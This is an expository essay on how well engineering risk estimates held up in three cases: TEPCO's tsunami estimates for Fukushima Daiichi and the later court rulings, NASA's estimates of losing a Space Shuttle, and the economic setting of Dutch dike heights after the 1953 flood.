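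- On the most pessimistic assumptions, there was a chance of about 10% in 50 years that a tsunami would test or overrun the plant's defences, as the Mail & Guardian reported in 2011. That is about 1 in 475 per year.

Epstein gives Japan's safety limit as one core-damage accident in 10,000 reactor-years, the same figure as the NRC's benchmark. Under the first result, tsunamis above 10 metres would cause accidents at a rate of at most a tenth of the limit, even if every one damaged a core. The second result is about 20 times the limit, so on those assumptions the plant could meet the limit only if no more than about 1 in 20 of these tsunamis damaged a core. Nobody could tell whether the plant met that condition, because engineers were still developing ways to calculate how a flooded plant would fail.

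TEPCO treated the exercise as a test of the method and did not read the results as actual frequencies. It kept the deterministic design height. Epstein was told this was because the society had not yet approved the probabilistic method.

The mean estimate looks much too low in hindsight. Even if each of Japan's 18 nuclear sites had faced a risk of 1 in 100,000 per year for 40 years, the chance of such a flood at any of them would have been less than 1%. Official estimates of shaking were no better. In January 2011 a government table listed the chance of very strong shaking at Fukushima Daiichi within 30 years as 0.0%, compared with 84% at the Hamaoka plant further south.

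### The 2008 calculations and the decision to wait

In 2006 Japan's Nuclear Safety Commission revised its earthquake guidelines, and the regulator told plant owners to recheck their plants. While preparing its response in 2008, TEPCO calculated the tsunami that the earthquake in the government's forecast would cause. The forecast did not include a detailed fault model, so TEPCO used one from an 1896 earthquake that had raised waves of up to 38 metres further north, and placed it off Fukushima. In the calculation, the water reached between 8.4 and 10.2 metres at the seawater pumps and 15.7 metres at the southern edge of the site, well above the ground level of 10 metres.

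TEPCO also modelled the Jōgan tsunami of 869, which researchers had reconstructed from sand layers it left inland. The estimated heights were 8.7 to 9.2 metres, enough to flood the pumps but not the main buildings. Studies of such layers suggested that large tsunamis had struck the Sendai region, north of the plant, about once every 800 to 1,100 years.

TEPCO decided to investigate further and build no protection in the meantime. It asked the Society of Civil Engineers to review the earthquake models, and in August 2010 it set up an internal working group on tsunami measures. TEPCO told the IAEA that it had waited because no magnitude 8 earthquake had been recorded off Fukushima, the 2002 method was the accepted standard, and the government's Central Disaster Management Council had declined to plan for such an earthquake. It also considered the evidence about the Jōgan tsunami incomplete.

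TEPCO dug five boreholes along the coast to look for sediment from the 869 tsunami. It found tsunami deposits at two places north of the plant and none at three places to the south, and concluded that the model did not quite fit these findings. The missing deposits were weak evidence against the model, at least near the plant. Synolakis and Kânoğlu quote a Japanese seismologist who pointed out that a high cliff had stood there, so a tsunami would not have left traces on top.

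In 2009 TEPCO raised pumps at Fukushima Daiichi after its tsunami estimate rose by 40 centimetres under the accepted method. It did nothing to protect the plant against a 10-metre increase calculated in 2008 outside that method. It reported the 2008 results to the regulator on 7 March 2011, four days before the tsunami. The regulator also showed little urgency, since the plant's tsunami recheck was not due until 2016.

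### Two plants with wider margins

Other owners had done more with similar evidence. At the Onagawa plant, 120 kilometres to the north, a committee of engineers estimated in 1968 that the largest tsunami would be about 3 metres high, close to TEPCO's figure. But the committee also considered the tsunamis of 869 and 1611, whose local heights nobody knew, and the company built the plant at an elevation of 14.8 metres. In 2011 the tsunami reached about 13 metres there and the ground sank by a metre, but the main wave did not reach the reactor buildings.

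Onagawa's engineers had more reason to worry about tsunamis than TEPCO's, because the coast north of Fukushima had a record of much larger ones and its narrow inlets amplify the waves. Still, the engineers chose a margin several times larger than the estimate, which protected the plant without anyone having to predict the earthquake.

The Tokai Daini plant, 100 kilometres south of Fukushima Daiichi, shows that a modest revision to a tsunami estimate could matter too. After the local government published a new tsunami scenario in 2007, the owner raised the plant's design tsunami height from 4.9 to 5.7 metres and built a wall around its seawater pumps. It finished the wall on 9 March 2011, two days before the tsunami, which reached 5.4 metres at the plant. Two of the three emergency generators survived.

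### Whether TEPCO should have foreseen the disaster

The parliamentary commission on the accident, NAIIC, called it "a profoundly manmade disaster" in 2012 and concluded that people could and should have foreseen it. Synolakis and Kânoğlu agree, arguing that good practice was to assume that the largest known earthquake could happen anywhere along the coast in question, a view the seismologist Ando had published decades earlier. In 2002 the IAEA recommended considering earthquakes within 150 kilometres of a plant, and in 2010 it extended the distance to 300 kilometres. Synolakis and Kânoğlu also found basic flaws in TEPCO's last study, presented in November 2010, which again gave 5.7 metres. For example, its simulation grid had 20-metre squares, too coarse to represent the breakwater in front of the plant.

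Acton and Hibbs are more cautious because warnings are much easier to recognise after a disaster, and write only that better practice "might" have predicted the tsunami. But they think TEPCO could have protected the plant without an accurate prediction, by moving emergency power supplies to higher ground or putting them in watertight rooms. European plants had strengthened their defences after a storm flooded the Blayais plant in France in 1999.

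TEPCO's defenders can reply that almost all the experts underestimated the earthquake. Japanese seismologists did not expect a magnitude 9 earthquake in that trench. The Headquarters itself had given a 99% chance of a magnitude 7.5 earthquake off Miyagi, close to where the 2011 earthquake started. The earthquake it forecast for the trench would have released less than a tenth of the energy that the 2011 one did. The Japan Society of Civil Engineers later admitted that its engineers and researchers had failed to estimate the scale of the event.

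Several wave trains also arrived at Fukushima Daiichi almost in step and reinforced each other. The IAEA says that nobody had realised this could happen. Acton and Hibbs disagree. They write that the effect was well understood and that the mistake was to simulate too small an earthquake. Their view has some support from the IAEA itself, which found that the 2002 method gave cautious heights when analysts placed a suitable earthquake off Fukushima.

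### The court rulings

Japanese courts disagreed on whether the 2002 forecast was reliable enough to create a legal duty. In July 2022, the Tokyo District Court ruled in a shareholder lawsuit that it was, and ordered four former TEPCO executives to pay the company about 13 trillion yen. The court thought that making the main buildings watertight could have prevented the disaster. In June 2025, the Tokyo High Court overturned this judgment, finding that the forecast had not given the executives sufficient grounds to foresee such a tsunami.

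Three former executives also faced criminal charges of negligence causing death. The Tokyo District Court acquitted them in 2019, reasoning that the forecast was not reliable enough to require them to shut the plant down. In March 2025 the Supreme Court upheld the acquittals of the two who were still alive.

In June 2022, the Supreme Court had ruled that the government was not liable to evacuees. It held that a seawall designed for the 2008 calculation would probably not have stopped the actual tsunami, which was much larger and also came over the eastern side of the site. The court did not decide whether the forecast was reliable. One of the four judges dissented, arguing that the government could have required watertight buildings as well as a seawall.

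### Wrong estimates and an unused one

TEPCO set aside the 15.7-metre estimate, which was close to the 15.5 metres that the water reached on the site, and acted on the 5.7-metre estimate instead. The higher estimate was accurate partly by luck, since it assumed a much smaller earthquake than the one that occurred and put the water at the shore about 3 metres too low. These errors give some support to the Supreme Court's argument about the seawall, but that argument does not count against watertight rooms, which work whichever side the water comes from.

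The courts considered whether the forecast was reliable enough to act on, whereas a risk analyst would ask how much weight it deserved. A sceptic might give it only a 1 in 10 chance of being right. If it was right, an earthquake would occur off Fukushima about once in 500 years. Assuming half of these earthquakes would flood the main buildings, the yearly chance of a flood would be 1 in 10,000, equal to the entire limit for core damage. To get down to 1 in 100,000, the upper end of TEPCO's mean estimate, the sceptic would have to give the forecast a 1 in 100 chance of being right.

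TEPCO had reasonable grounds to doubt the forecast, but little reason to be 99% sure it was wrong. By leaving the plant unprotected until the review was finished, it gave the forecast no weight in the meantime.

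## NASA's estimates of losing a Space Shuttle

The Space Shuttle is a better test of a predicted disaster rate than any reactor. NASA flew it 135 times between 1981 and 2011 and lost two shuttles with their crews. Challenger broke up 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, on the 25th flight, and Columbia broke up during re-entry on 1 February 2003, on the 113th. Before the first accident, estimates from people inside the programme differed by a factor of 1,000, so even two losses are enough to show that some were badly wrong.

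### Estimates from managers and engineers

*Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle* compares NASA engineers' and managers' estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle and its crew. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the Rogers Commission, wrote it as an appendix to the commission's report to the president on the Challenger accident. Working engineers put the chance near 1 in 100 per flight, while managers put it near 1 in 100,000. At the managers' rate, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one.

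Feynman did not carry out a formal expert elicitation. He read the records of the reviews that cleared each flight, interviewed managers and engineers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, and talked informally with engineers at Rocketdyne, which built the shuttle's main engines. For those engines he reported four separate estimates:

| Source of the estimate | Chance of failure |
|---|---|
| NASA management | 1 in 100,000 |
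| Engineers at Rocketdyne | 1 in 10,000 |
| Engineers at Marshall | 1 in 300 |
| An independent engineer advising NASA | 1 or 2 in 100 |

The engineers' estimates differed from one another by a factor of at least 100, so it is too simple to say that engineers knew the risk and managers did not.

Feynman also made his own rough estimate for the engines. They had failed seriously about 16 times in 250,000 seconds of running, 13 of them in the first half of that time. He thought it reasonable to expect at least one more surprise in the next 250,000 seconds. An engine runs for about 500 seconds on a mission, so this is 1 in 500 per engine per mission, not counting known but unsolved problems. The flight record is weak evidence about which engine estimate was best. Neither shuttle disaster began in the main engines, but 135 flights without such a disaster would have a 76% chance at a rate of 1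 in 500 per flight and a 26% chance at 1 in 100.

### The rocket records that NASA overruled

The shuttle's two boosters were solid-fuel rockets, a type with a long flight record. Louis Ullian, the range safety officer, counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 flights, or about 1 in 25. Feynman thought 1 in 50 was fairer for mature designs, because the total included the first flights of new rockets. He thought special care might bring the rate below 1 in 100, but probably not to 1 in 1,000. These rates are per rocket, so the shuttle's risk of a booster failure was about double.

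NASA had seen such figures before the accident. It planned to use the shuttle to launch Galileo, a spacecraft carrying plutonium that an accident could scatter, and therefore needed risk estimates. Jones, in *The Challenger tragedy was caused by an Apollo mistake, terminating risk analysis*, describes three studies:

- In the first, analysts found a failure rate of about 1 in 40 for solid-fuel boosters. NASA decided to assume 1 in 1,000, or even 1 in 10,000, as an "engineering judgment".
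- The Air Force criticised the first study for collecting failure data and then disregarding it, apparently on the sponsor's instructions. Its own reading of the record was about 1 in 100.
- NASA's Johnson Space Center did an internal analysis and gave a booster failure a probability of 1 in 100,000.

Paté-Cornell and Dillon's *Probabilistic risk analysis for the NASA space shuttle* (2001) describes a similar problem with other early studies, such as a 1981 analysis of hazards to people near the launch site. The studies had small budgets, and NASA required the analysts to treat its experts' opinions as data. The analysts estimated the chance of losing a shuttle at one in several thousand.

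The managers' figures were inconsistent. If the boosters and the main engines each had a 1 in 100,000 chance of destroying the shuttle, the risk from those two sources alone would be 1 in 50,000.

NASA officials defended departing from the record by arguing that it came from unmanned rockets and that engineers take more care when people are aboard. That could justify some reduction in the estimated risk, but 1 in 100,000 is 2,500 times lower than 1 in 40. The officials also wrote that for a crewed vehicle the probability of success "is necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman asked whether this meant that the probability was close to 1 or that it ought to be. Jones thinks NASA had come to state the risk it considered acceptable without checking whether the shuttle achieved it, which would make 1 in 100,000 a target rather than an estimate.

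Feynman offered two explanations for the managers' confidence. They may have wanted to protect NASA's funding, or they may have believed their own estimate because they communicated so badly with their engineers. The sociologist Diane Vaughan, whose work Jones summarises, later argued that the managers had sincerely followed NASA's rules and had gradually come to see damage to the boosters as normal, in which case replacing the managers would not have solved the problem.

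### Reading past survival as a safety margin

Challenger broke up because a rubber O-ring sealing a joint in the right-hand booster let hot gas escape towards the main fuel tank. Gas had damaged O-rings on earlier flights, once eroding a ring to a depth of one-third of its radius. In an experiment, engineers had found that a ring failed only when cut to a depth of a full radius, so officials claimed "a safety factor of three".

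Feynman explained the mistake by comparing the O-ring to a bridge. If engineers design a bridge to carry three times its expected load, it has a safety factor of three. If a beam cracks a third of the way through under the expected load, the bridge has no safety factor, even though it is still standing, because the design did not allow for any crack. The booster's designers had not intended the O-rings to erode at all. The erosion showed that they did not understand the joint, so they had no grounds to assume the next flight would not cause three times as much damage.

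Officials also relied on a formula in which the depth of O-ring erosion was proportional to the heat raised to the power 0.58. Engineers had chosen the exponent to fit data from a similar material. Some measurements were twice what the formula predicted and others were half. Erosion at twice the predicted depth would reach two thirds of the ring's radius instead of one third, even without the uncertainty about how strongly the gas would hit the ring.

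Feynman found the same gradual weakening of standards in the rules for the main engines. Originally, NASA would certify an engine for a given running time only if two test engines had run for twice as long without failing. When turbine blades cracked, NASA changed the rule to a limit of 1,375 seconds, the running time at which inspectors had found the earliest cracks. However, he praised the team that checked the shuttle's flight software, because it treated every error it found in testing as serious.

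The 24 successful flights before Challenger were weak evidence for the managers' figure, because even at the engineers' failure rate there was a 79% chance of 24 successes in a row. The damaged O-rings were much more informative. Paté-Cornell and Dillon cite a later Bayesian analysis by Kaplan showing that the near misses before Challenger could have supported a much higher estimate of the risk.

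### Why NASA had stopped calculating

NASA had turned against such calculations during the Apollo moon programme. According to Jones, one analysis gave less than a 5% chance of success. NASA's administrator stopped the work because he feared that the numbers "could do irreparable harm". NASA's guide to risk assessment introduces the story with "Legend has it", so the details may be unreliable. But Paté-Cornell and Dillon agree that pessimistic results discouraged NASA from using the method.

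One explanation for the overly pessimistic estimates is that analysts handled uncertainty by using a deliberately high failure rate for each subsystem instead of an average one, and the pessimism accumulated. If a mission needs 300 parts to work and each has an average failure chance of 1 in 1,000, the chance that all of them work is 74%. If the analyst uses 1 in 100 for each part to be safe, the calculated chance falls to 5%.

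Astronauts landed on the moon and returned in six of seven attempts. If each attempt had a 5% chance of success, the probability of a record that good would be about 1 in 10 million. But the low estimate may have referred to an early design, and Jones credits the fear of failure with making engineers unusually careful.

NASA's engineers turned to listing the ways each component could fail and the consequences of each failure. They put components whose failure could destroy the shuttle on a critical items list. This helped them find weak points, but not judge which were most likely to fail. When NASA reviewed the list after Challenger, it grew from 2,369 items to 4,686. These were far too many to fix at once, so NASA needed a way to rank them.

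Jones argues that the decision to end risk analysis was the fundamental cause of the Challenger disaster, because it allowed designers to put the crew beside the rockets with no means of escape. An honest estimate during design might have led to a safer shuttle. But NASA received unwelcome estimates in the 1980s and replaced them, which suggests that more analysis would have helped little unless managers were willing to accept the results.

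### Estimates after Challenger and the missing foam

The Rogers Commission asked for an outside audit of NASA's risk assessment, and a National Research Council committee spent 14 months on it. The committee found that NASA had based its earlier numbers almost entirely on subjective judgment, although relevant test data existed, and recommended quantitative methods. Many at NASA still resisted because they thought a full probabilistic risk assessment was too expensive and distrusted Bayesian probabilities as subjective.

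NASA nevertheless began to commission assessments. Broad (2005), in *NASA Puts Shuttle Mission's Risk at 1 in 100*, reported how the official figure had changed. The table combines his figures with those from Paté-Cornell and Dillon and from *2009 Space Shuttle Probabilistic Risk Assessment Overview* by Hamlin, Canga and colleagues.

| Year | Chance of losing a shuttle per flight | Notes |
|---|---|---|
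| 1988 | 1 in 50 | |
| 1989 | 1 in 78 | Median for the Galileo launch, ascent only |
| 1995 | 1 in 145 | Range from 1 in 76 to 1 in 230 |
| 1998 | 1 in 254 | Estimate in use when Columbia was lost |
| 2005 | About 1 in 100 | First flight after Columbia |
| 2006 | 1 in 67 | Range from 1 in 45 to 1 in 100 |
| 2009 | 1 in 85 | Range from 1 in 59 to 1 in 123 |

The estimated risk fell steadily until the Columbia accident, partly because analysts had left out some sources of risk. The 1995 study was the first to cover a whole mission, but it omitted micrometeoroid impacts on anything other than the heat-shield tiles, as well as components that the analysts assumed to be unimportant. In 2009 Hamlin and colleagues ranked impacts by micrometeoroids and orbiting debris as the largest single danger, at 1 in 277.

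Columbia was lost because a piece of insulating foam came off the external fuel tank during launch and broke the heat protection on the front edge of the left wing. Hot gas entered the wing during re-entry. NASA had known about falling foam since the first shuttle flight. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003) found that designers had required the tank to shed no debris, yet technicians had to replace more than 300 tiles after the first flight. During the Challenger inquiry, the shuttle's programme manager cited a contractor's worries about foam as an example of how well NASA managed risk.

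One study, by Paté-Cornell and Fischbeck in the early 1990s, did include foam insulation from the tank among the causes of damage to the black tiles under the shuttle. It estimated that the tiles contributed about 10% of the total risk, and that 15% of the tiles accounted for 85% of the tile risk, so inspectors could check those first. But different NASA centres managed the tank and the tiles, which made the danger of tank debris hitting the tiles easy to miss. The study also covered only the tiles, whereas the foam that destroyed Columbia hit carbon panels on the wing's edge.

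NASA's official estimate of total risk did not realistically account for foam damage until after the Columbia accident, according to *NASA says shuttle risk overstated yet some risk unavoidable*. In the 2006 assessment, debris striking the heat shield during launch was the largest risk, at 1 in 250, as large as the total risk NASA had stated for Columbia's last flight. By 2009, changes to the foam, inspections in orbit and plans for repair or rescue had cut the debris risk to 1 in 840.

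The estimate of 1 in 254 largely left out a known danger, which is a better reason to reject it than the loss of Columbia. At that rate, there was a 29% chance of at least one loss in the 88 flights after Challenger, up to and including Columbia's last, so Columbia's loss alone does not refute the estimate.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that safety staff had often accepted critical risks without quantitative support, even when they had the tools to assess them. In 1999 an independent team warned NASA against using past success to justify greater risk. Feynman had made the same complaint about the O-rings in 1986.

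### The retrospective estimate

Near the end of the programme, NASA's analysts used what they had learned in 30 years to recalculate the risk of the early flights. Pearlman (2011) quotes their results from the newspaper Florida Today in *First shuttle flights had 1 in 9 chance of tragedy*. The analysts put the chance of disaster at 1 in 9 on each of the first nine flights and 1 in 10 on each of the next 16, the last of which was the flight that destroyed Challenger. By 2011, the estimated chance had fallen to 1 in 90.

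Hamlin (2011), in *Shuttle Risk Progression*, found that the shuttle's risk fell in steps, mostly after NASA had learned from the two accidents what to fix. Engineers often expect a new machine to become a little safer with each use, but the shuttle's risk hardly fell during its first 25 flights. Some changes increased the risk, and a follow-up, *Shuttle Risk Progression* (2013), gives the disabling of the ejection seats as an example.

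These early figures may be somewhat high. If they were correct, NASA would have lost an average of 2.6 shuttles in the first 25 flights, but it lost one. The chance of completing the 24 flights before Challenger safely would have been only 7%. However, the chance of losing at most one shuttle in 25 flights would have been 25%, so the figures are still consistent with the record.

The raw record of rocket failures would have been a much better starting point than NASA's judgment. Ullian's full record of 1 failure in about 25 rockets, doubled for two boosters, gives roughly 1 in 12. This is close to the retrospective estimate, though partly by luck, since that estimate covers dangers beyond the boosters. Feynman had lowered the rate by leaving out the early failures of new rockets, but the shuttle was itself a new rocket. Cross and Vesely's *Synthesizing a New Launch Vehicle Failure Probability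 Based on Historical Flight Data* notes that new launch vehicles have failed much more often on early flights than PRAs predicted, because analysts usually model a mature vehicle. John Shannon, the shuttle programme manager in 2011, was therefore too generous in saying that there had been no way to know the real risk at the time.

### How the estimates compare with two losses in 135 flights

If each flight has the same independent chance *p* of disaster, the probability of two or more losses in 135 flights is

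P(2 or more) = 1 − (1 − p)¹³⁵ − 135 × p × (1 − p)¹³⁴.

| Chance of disaster per flight | At least one loss in the first 25 flights | Two or more losses in 135 flights |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 (managers) | 1 in 4,000 | 1 in 1.1 million |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2.5% | 0.8% |
| 1 in 254 (NASA in 1998) | 9% | 10% |
| 1 in 100 (engineers) | 22% | 39% |

Suppose someone had been 99.9% sure of the managers' figure in 1981 and thought the engineers' figure was the only alternative. By Bayes' theorem, her confidence in the managers' figure would have fallen to 56% after the Challenger accident and to 0.4% after all 135 flights.

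Hamlin and colleagues wrote in 2009 that their estimate of 1 in 85 agreed closely with the record at that point, two losses in 129 flights. This agreement supports the estimate less than it seems to, because the analysts knew about both accidents when they built the model. Their estimate also describes the improved shuttle, while the record includes the early flights, which were far more dangerous according to the retrospective.

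Two accidents are too few to determine the Shuttle's loss rate precisely. The chance of exactly two losses in 135 flights is 25% if the true rate is 1 in 50 and 24% if it is 1 in 100. Feynman had put the risk at "the order of a percent" and added that it was difficult to be more accurate.

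## Setting the height of Dutch dikes

On 1 February 1953 a storm surge broke through the sea dikes of the south-western Netherlands, killed 1,835 people and drove more than 72,000 from their homes. At the Hook of Holland, near Rotterdam, the water rose to 3.85 metres above NAP, the Dutch reference level, which is close to mean sea level. The previous record there was 3.28 metres. These figures come from the final report of the Delta Committee (1962). The government had set up the committee less than three weeks after the flood to work out how to prevent another. One of its advisers, the mathematician David van Dantzig, treated the height of a dike as an economic problem and calculated how low a chance of flooding was worth paying for.

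### From the highest known flood to a probability

Dutch engineers traditionally built dikes to withstand the highest flood on record. In 1920 a committee assumed that the strongest wind effect yet observed was the strongest possible, and concluded that the water at the Hook of Holland could reach 3.40 metres. The 1953 flood exceeded that level by 45 centimetres.

*The development of the Dutch Flood safety strategy* (Voorendt, 2015) describes a better method that predated the disaster. In 1939 Pieter Wemelsfelder, an engineer at the government's water agency, Rijkswaterstaat, counted how often high tides between 1888 and 1937 exceeded each level. On a logarithmic scale the results lay close to a straight line, so each extra step in height made a flood rarer by about the same factor, and he found no sign of a maximum height. A new committee used his work to set a design level of about 4 metres,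 which had a 1 in 300 chance of being exceeded each year. In 1942 it reported that most dikes in the northern delta were unreliable, and in 1946 a secret Rijkswaterstaat document listed almost 60 kilometres of substandard dike in the province of Zeeland. Like TEPCO before 2011, the authorities had an estimate high enough to warn them but did not act on it in time.

### Van Dantzig's optimum

The model that van Dantzig (1956) published in *Economic Decision Problems for Flood Prevention* has four parts:

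- Raising a dike by X metres costs a fixed sum I₀ plus k for each metre.
- The yearly chance that the sea rises above the dike falls from p₀ to p₀·exp(−αX).
- If that happens, the flood destroys everything behind the dike, worth V.
- Future losses count for less than present ones, at a discount rate of δ per year. An expected loss of pV every year for ever is then worth pV/δ today.

The total cost of a raised dike is therefore

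I₀ + kX + p₀·exp(−αX)·V/δ.

An extra centimetre is worth building as long as it costs less than the expected loss it prevents. The two are equal when k = αpV/δ, which gives the optimum flood probability:

p = δk/(αV).

So people should accept a higher chance of flooding where dikes are expensive, and a lower one where a flood would do more damage. The optimal chance doesn't depend on p₀, the present chance of a flood, which only determines how much the dike has to be raised.

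Van Dantzig applied the formula to central Holland, the low-lying area between Rotterdam and Amsterdam that includes The Hague. The values below are from his contribution to the Mathematisch Centrum's *Rapport Delta Commissie 3* (1960).

| Quantity | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| k | 40 million guilders per metre | Engineers' cost estimates |
| α | 2.97 per metre | Water levels at the Hook of Holland |
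| V | 24.2 billion guilders | Statistics office's estimate of capital goods and durable possessions |
| δ | 1.5% per year | Interest rate minus economic growth |

The optimal chance of a flood is 0.015 × 40 million ÷ (2.97 × 24.2 billion), or about 8 in a million per year. Later writers usually give it as 1 in 125,000. With this α, an extra 23 centimetres of height halves the chance of a flood, and 78 centimetres divides it by ten. Van Dantzig put the chance of a level above 5 metres at 1.5 in 10,000, which is 18 times the optimum, so the dikes needed almost another metre to withstand a level of about 6 metres.

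Raising the dikes to 5 metres was much easier to justify than adding another metre. If the dikes failed whenever the water reached its 1953 level, which van Dantzig thought had a 0.45% chance of happening each year, the discounted expected loss was about 7.3 billion guilders. Raising them to 5 metres would cost 110 million and cut the loss to 242 million. The next metre would cost about 39 million and cut it to 13.5 million. The estimated benefit of the first step could be 60 times too high and the work would still pay for itself, but the estimate for the next metre could be only six times too high.

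He also calculated that building a dike too low wastes more money than building it too high by the same amount, so it is better to build higher when in doubt. Building 46 centimetres too high wastes as much money as 21 centimetres of dike height costs, while building 46 centimetres too low wastes as much as 53 centimetres costs.

### Extending a century of tide records

The line through the water levels was well supported only at heights that many floods had reached. Between 1859 and 1958 the sea at the Hook of Holland rose above 2.91 metres seven times, but above 3.28 metres only once, in 1953. To find the level with a 1 in 10,000 chance of being exceeded in any year, the committee had to extend the line to events a hundred times rarer than the 100-year record could show directly.

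Van Dantzig saw reasons to think the line could be wrong in either direction. Friction should make extremely high levels rarer than a straight line implies, but the highest observed floods were more frequent than it implies, perhaps because a different type of storm had caused them. When his colleagues analysed only storms that had followed a particular track, the extra height needed to halve the probability rose from 21 to 25 centimetres. If both lines give the same level for a once-in-100-years flood, a level with a probability of 1 in 10,000 a year on the original line has a probability of 1 in 4,800 on the new one.

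The committee had first arrived at 5 metres by asking how much worse the 1953 storm could have been. A higher tide would have added 44 centimetres, a worse storm track 30, a peak that coincided with high tide 21, and resonance in the North Sea 20. These add up to 1.15 metres, which brings the observed 3.85 metres to 5. Each part could have been worse still, so 5 metres was not a maximum, and the sum did not show how likely that level was. The committee therefore asked van Dantzig's institute, the Mathematical Centre in Amsterdam, how rare such a level was. The Centre estimated the 1 in 10,000 level at about 5.1 metres, and after some discussion it called 5 metres "not entirely unacceptable", though on the low side.

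Later analysis broadly supports this partly negotiated figure. In 2014 Henk Jan Verhagen of Delft University of Technology analysed 150 years of storm surges and estimated the 1 in 10,000 level at 4.84 metres. By his estimate, the sea would exceed 5 metres about once in 17,000 years. This is only a partial check, because he also assumed an exponential distribution and used many of the same floods.

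### Lives, interest rates and guesses

Van Dantzig had only rough ranges for most of his constants. He described them as limits that competent specialists took for granted rather than statistical confidence intervals, so they were a kind of informal expert elicitation. With the least favourable value of every constant, the safe height was 6.73 metres. He considered that combination too pessimistic and settled on about 6 metres.

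Van Dantzig was most reluctant to put a price on lives. One economist had valued road deaths by what the victims would have produced minus what they would have consumed, which made the value negative for newborn girls and for women of almost any age. Van Dantzig rejected this as a basis for protecting a population. He also tried 100,000 guilders per life, which for the 1,800 deaths of 1953 would add little more than 10% to the damage and 3 centimetres to the height of the dikes. He thought such a small addition was technically pointless and psychologically unacceptable. Instead he suggested multiplying the material damage by a factor, perhaps 2, to cover deaths, cultural losses and social disruption together. For the 1953 flood, doubling the damage would add roughly a million guilders per death. He wrote that the factor required "a decision by the responsible authorities rather than by scientists",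 and left it out of the figure of 1 in 125,000.

The discount rate was just as uncertain. Interest rates were between 3.5% and 4.5%, and estimates of economic growth were between 1.5% and 2.5%, so the discount rate, which is the difference between them, could be anywhere from 1% to 3%. Over that range, the optimum probability varies from 1 in 180,000 to 1 in 60,000. Van Dantzig found it hard to see why the safety of later generations should depend on the interest rate at a haphazardly chosen moment, but he had nothing better to use.

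These uncertainties affect the acceptable probability of a flood much more than the best dike height. Tripling the discount rate triples that probability but lowers the best height by only 37 centimetres, and doubling the flood damage raises the height by 23 centimetres. Because the height depends on the logarithm of the inputs, van Dantzig could be fairly confident in the height he recommended but much less sure of the flood probability.

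He also acknowledged that his probability covered only dangers from weather and sea. An enemy might breach a dike in wartime. He saw no sense in putting a number on this risk, but he doubted that anyone would be optimistic enough to think it as unlikely as the floods he had calculated. He therefore recommended inner dikes to divide central Holland into watertight compartments, like those in a ship.

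### Why the committee chose 1 in 10,000

The Delta Committee adopted 5 metres and 1 in 10,000 per year for central Holland. The NRC later used the same probability as its benchmark for core damage. The committee accepted about 1 in 4,000 per year for the south-west and much of the northern coast, where it thought less was at stake.

The committee mainly argued that van Dantzig had calculated a disaster level, at which the dikes fail and the area loses everything, whereas it was setting a design level, at which the dikes must still be completely safe. A well-built dike would have strength in reserve. The two figures are compatible if a dike built to the committee's standard fails in only about 8% of the cases in which the water exceeds its design level. The committee lacked the data to show this, because engineers could not yet calculate how likely a dike was to fail.

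The committee also distrusted the economic calculation, and it rejected the factor of 2 because van Dantzig had already assumed total destruction. It thought society should weigh floods against other risks, and it checked that the country could afford the work. The south-western defences would cost 2.0 to 2.2 billion guilders over 20 to 25 years, less than 0.5% of national expenditure each year. According to Voorendt, van Dantzig replied that the committee would one day regret setting such a low standard.

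On the rivers, officials could pursue other aims without changing the official flood probability, because the flow assigned to that probability depended on the extrapolation method. In 1977 a committee set the standard for the main river dikes at 1 in 1,250 per year, equivalent to a flow in the Rhine of 16,500 cubic metres per second. Residents and conservationists were by then fighting dike works that destroyed houses, trees and old landscapes. In the early 1990s another committee kept the probability but adopted the result of a different extrapolation method, which cut the flow to 15,000, mainly to limit the building work. In 1995 the Rhine and Meuse rose so high that the authorities evacuated at least 200,000 people, and after a review in 2001 the government raised the flow to 16,000, again without changing the probability.

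### Seepage, sliding and the VNK2 study

A dike can fail while the water is well below its top. Seepage can carry away sand from under a clay dike until the dike collapses, and a waterlogged dike can slide. *Optimal safety standards for dike-ring areas* (Eijgenraam, 2006) explains that the legal standards rested on the assumption that, in a well-built dike, such failures are about ten times less likely than overflow.

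The national flood-risk study VNK2 tested that assumption for dike rings, which are areas enclosed by dikes, dunes or high ground. TU Delft's *Optimization Example*, a textbook chapter, reports that river dike rings designed for water levels with a yearly chance of 1 in 1,250 often had a yearly chance of flooding of about 1 in 100. The reserve strength that the Delta Committee had counted on was missing there, mainly because of weaknesses in the ground and the dikes. Raising such a dike hardly helps. If overflow contributes 1 in 1,250 to the yearly chance of flooding, making overflow ten times rarer reduces the total only from 1 in 100 to 1 in 108.

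The VNK2 estimates may in turn be too high. If each of the 22 dike rings that Eijgenraam studied in the river area had an independent 1 in 100 chance of flooding per year, one would flood every four or five years on average, and nothing like that has happened since 1953. But they are not independent, since the same high water threatens many of them at once. If they all flooded in the same years, the chance of 60 years without a flood would be 55%. A calculated chance of 1 in 100 can also partly reflect ignorance of the soil under a dike, which borings could reduce without any strengthening of the dike.

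### Correcting the treatment of growth

Eijgenraam showed that the flood probability should fall over time as the economy grows, so that the expected yearly loss stays within a fixed band. Van Dantzig had allowed for growth by subtracting the growth rate from the interest rate, but he assumed that each later raising would restore the same flood probability. If the property behind a dike doubles in value, the same probability means twice the expected loss, while raising the dike another 23 centimetres may cost about as much as before.

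Under the best policy, the expected loss rises slowly with economic growth, subsidence and rising water, then drops sharply each time another raising becomes worthwhile. Van Dantzig had not asked when to build, because in 1953 the answer was obvious. Eijgenraam concluded that a dike should be raised only when the first-year benefits cover the first-year costs. A positive total return is not enough, because with growing wealth almost any dike will eventually prove worth its cost, even if it would be better to wait 20 years. The later paper *Optimal Strategies for Flood Prevention* gives an explicit solution in which dikes are raised at regular intervals.

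Eijgenraam also recalculated central Holland and agreed with van Dantzig that the committee's standard seemed too low. In 2008 a second Delta Committee advised making every standard ten times stricter, at a cost of 11.5 billion euros. A larger study, *Economically Efficient Standards to Protect the Netherlands Against Flooding* (Eijgenraam, Kind and colleagues, 2014), found this worthwhile in only three regions, which reduced the cost to 3.7 billion euros: parts of the Rhine and Meuse area, southern Flevoland, and some dike rings near Rotterdam. For central Holland's coast and the tidal rivers, it found that the efficient standards were generally between 1 in 4,000 and 1 in 10,000, far less strict than van Dantzig's 1 in 125,000.

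Better damage estimates are probably much of the reason. Van Dantzig had assumed that one flood would destroy everything in central Holland, whereas the new study simulated how far the water would spread and how deep it would get. It found that floods would be deepest along the rivers, where the old standards were weakest. It also used a survey of people living behind dikes to value a life at about 6 million euros, compared with 2.5 million for road safety.

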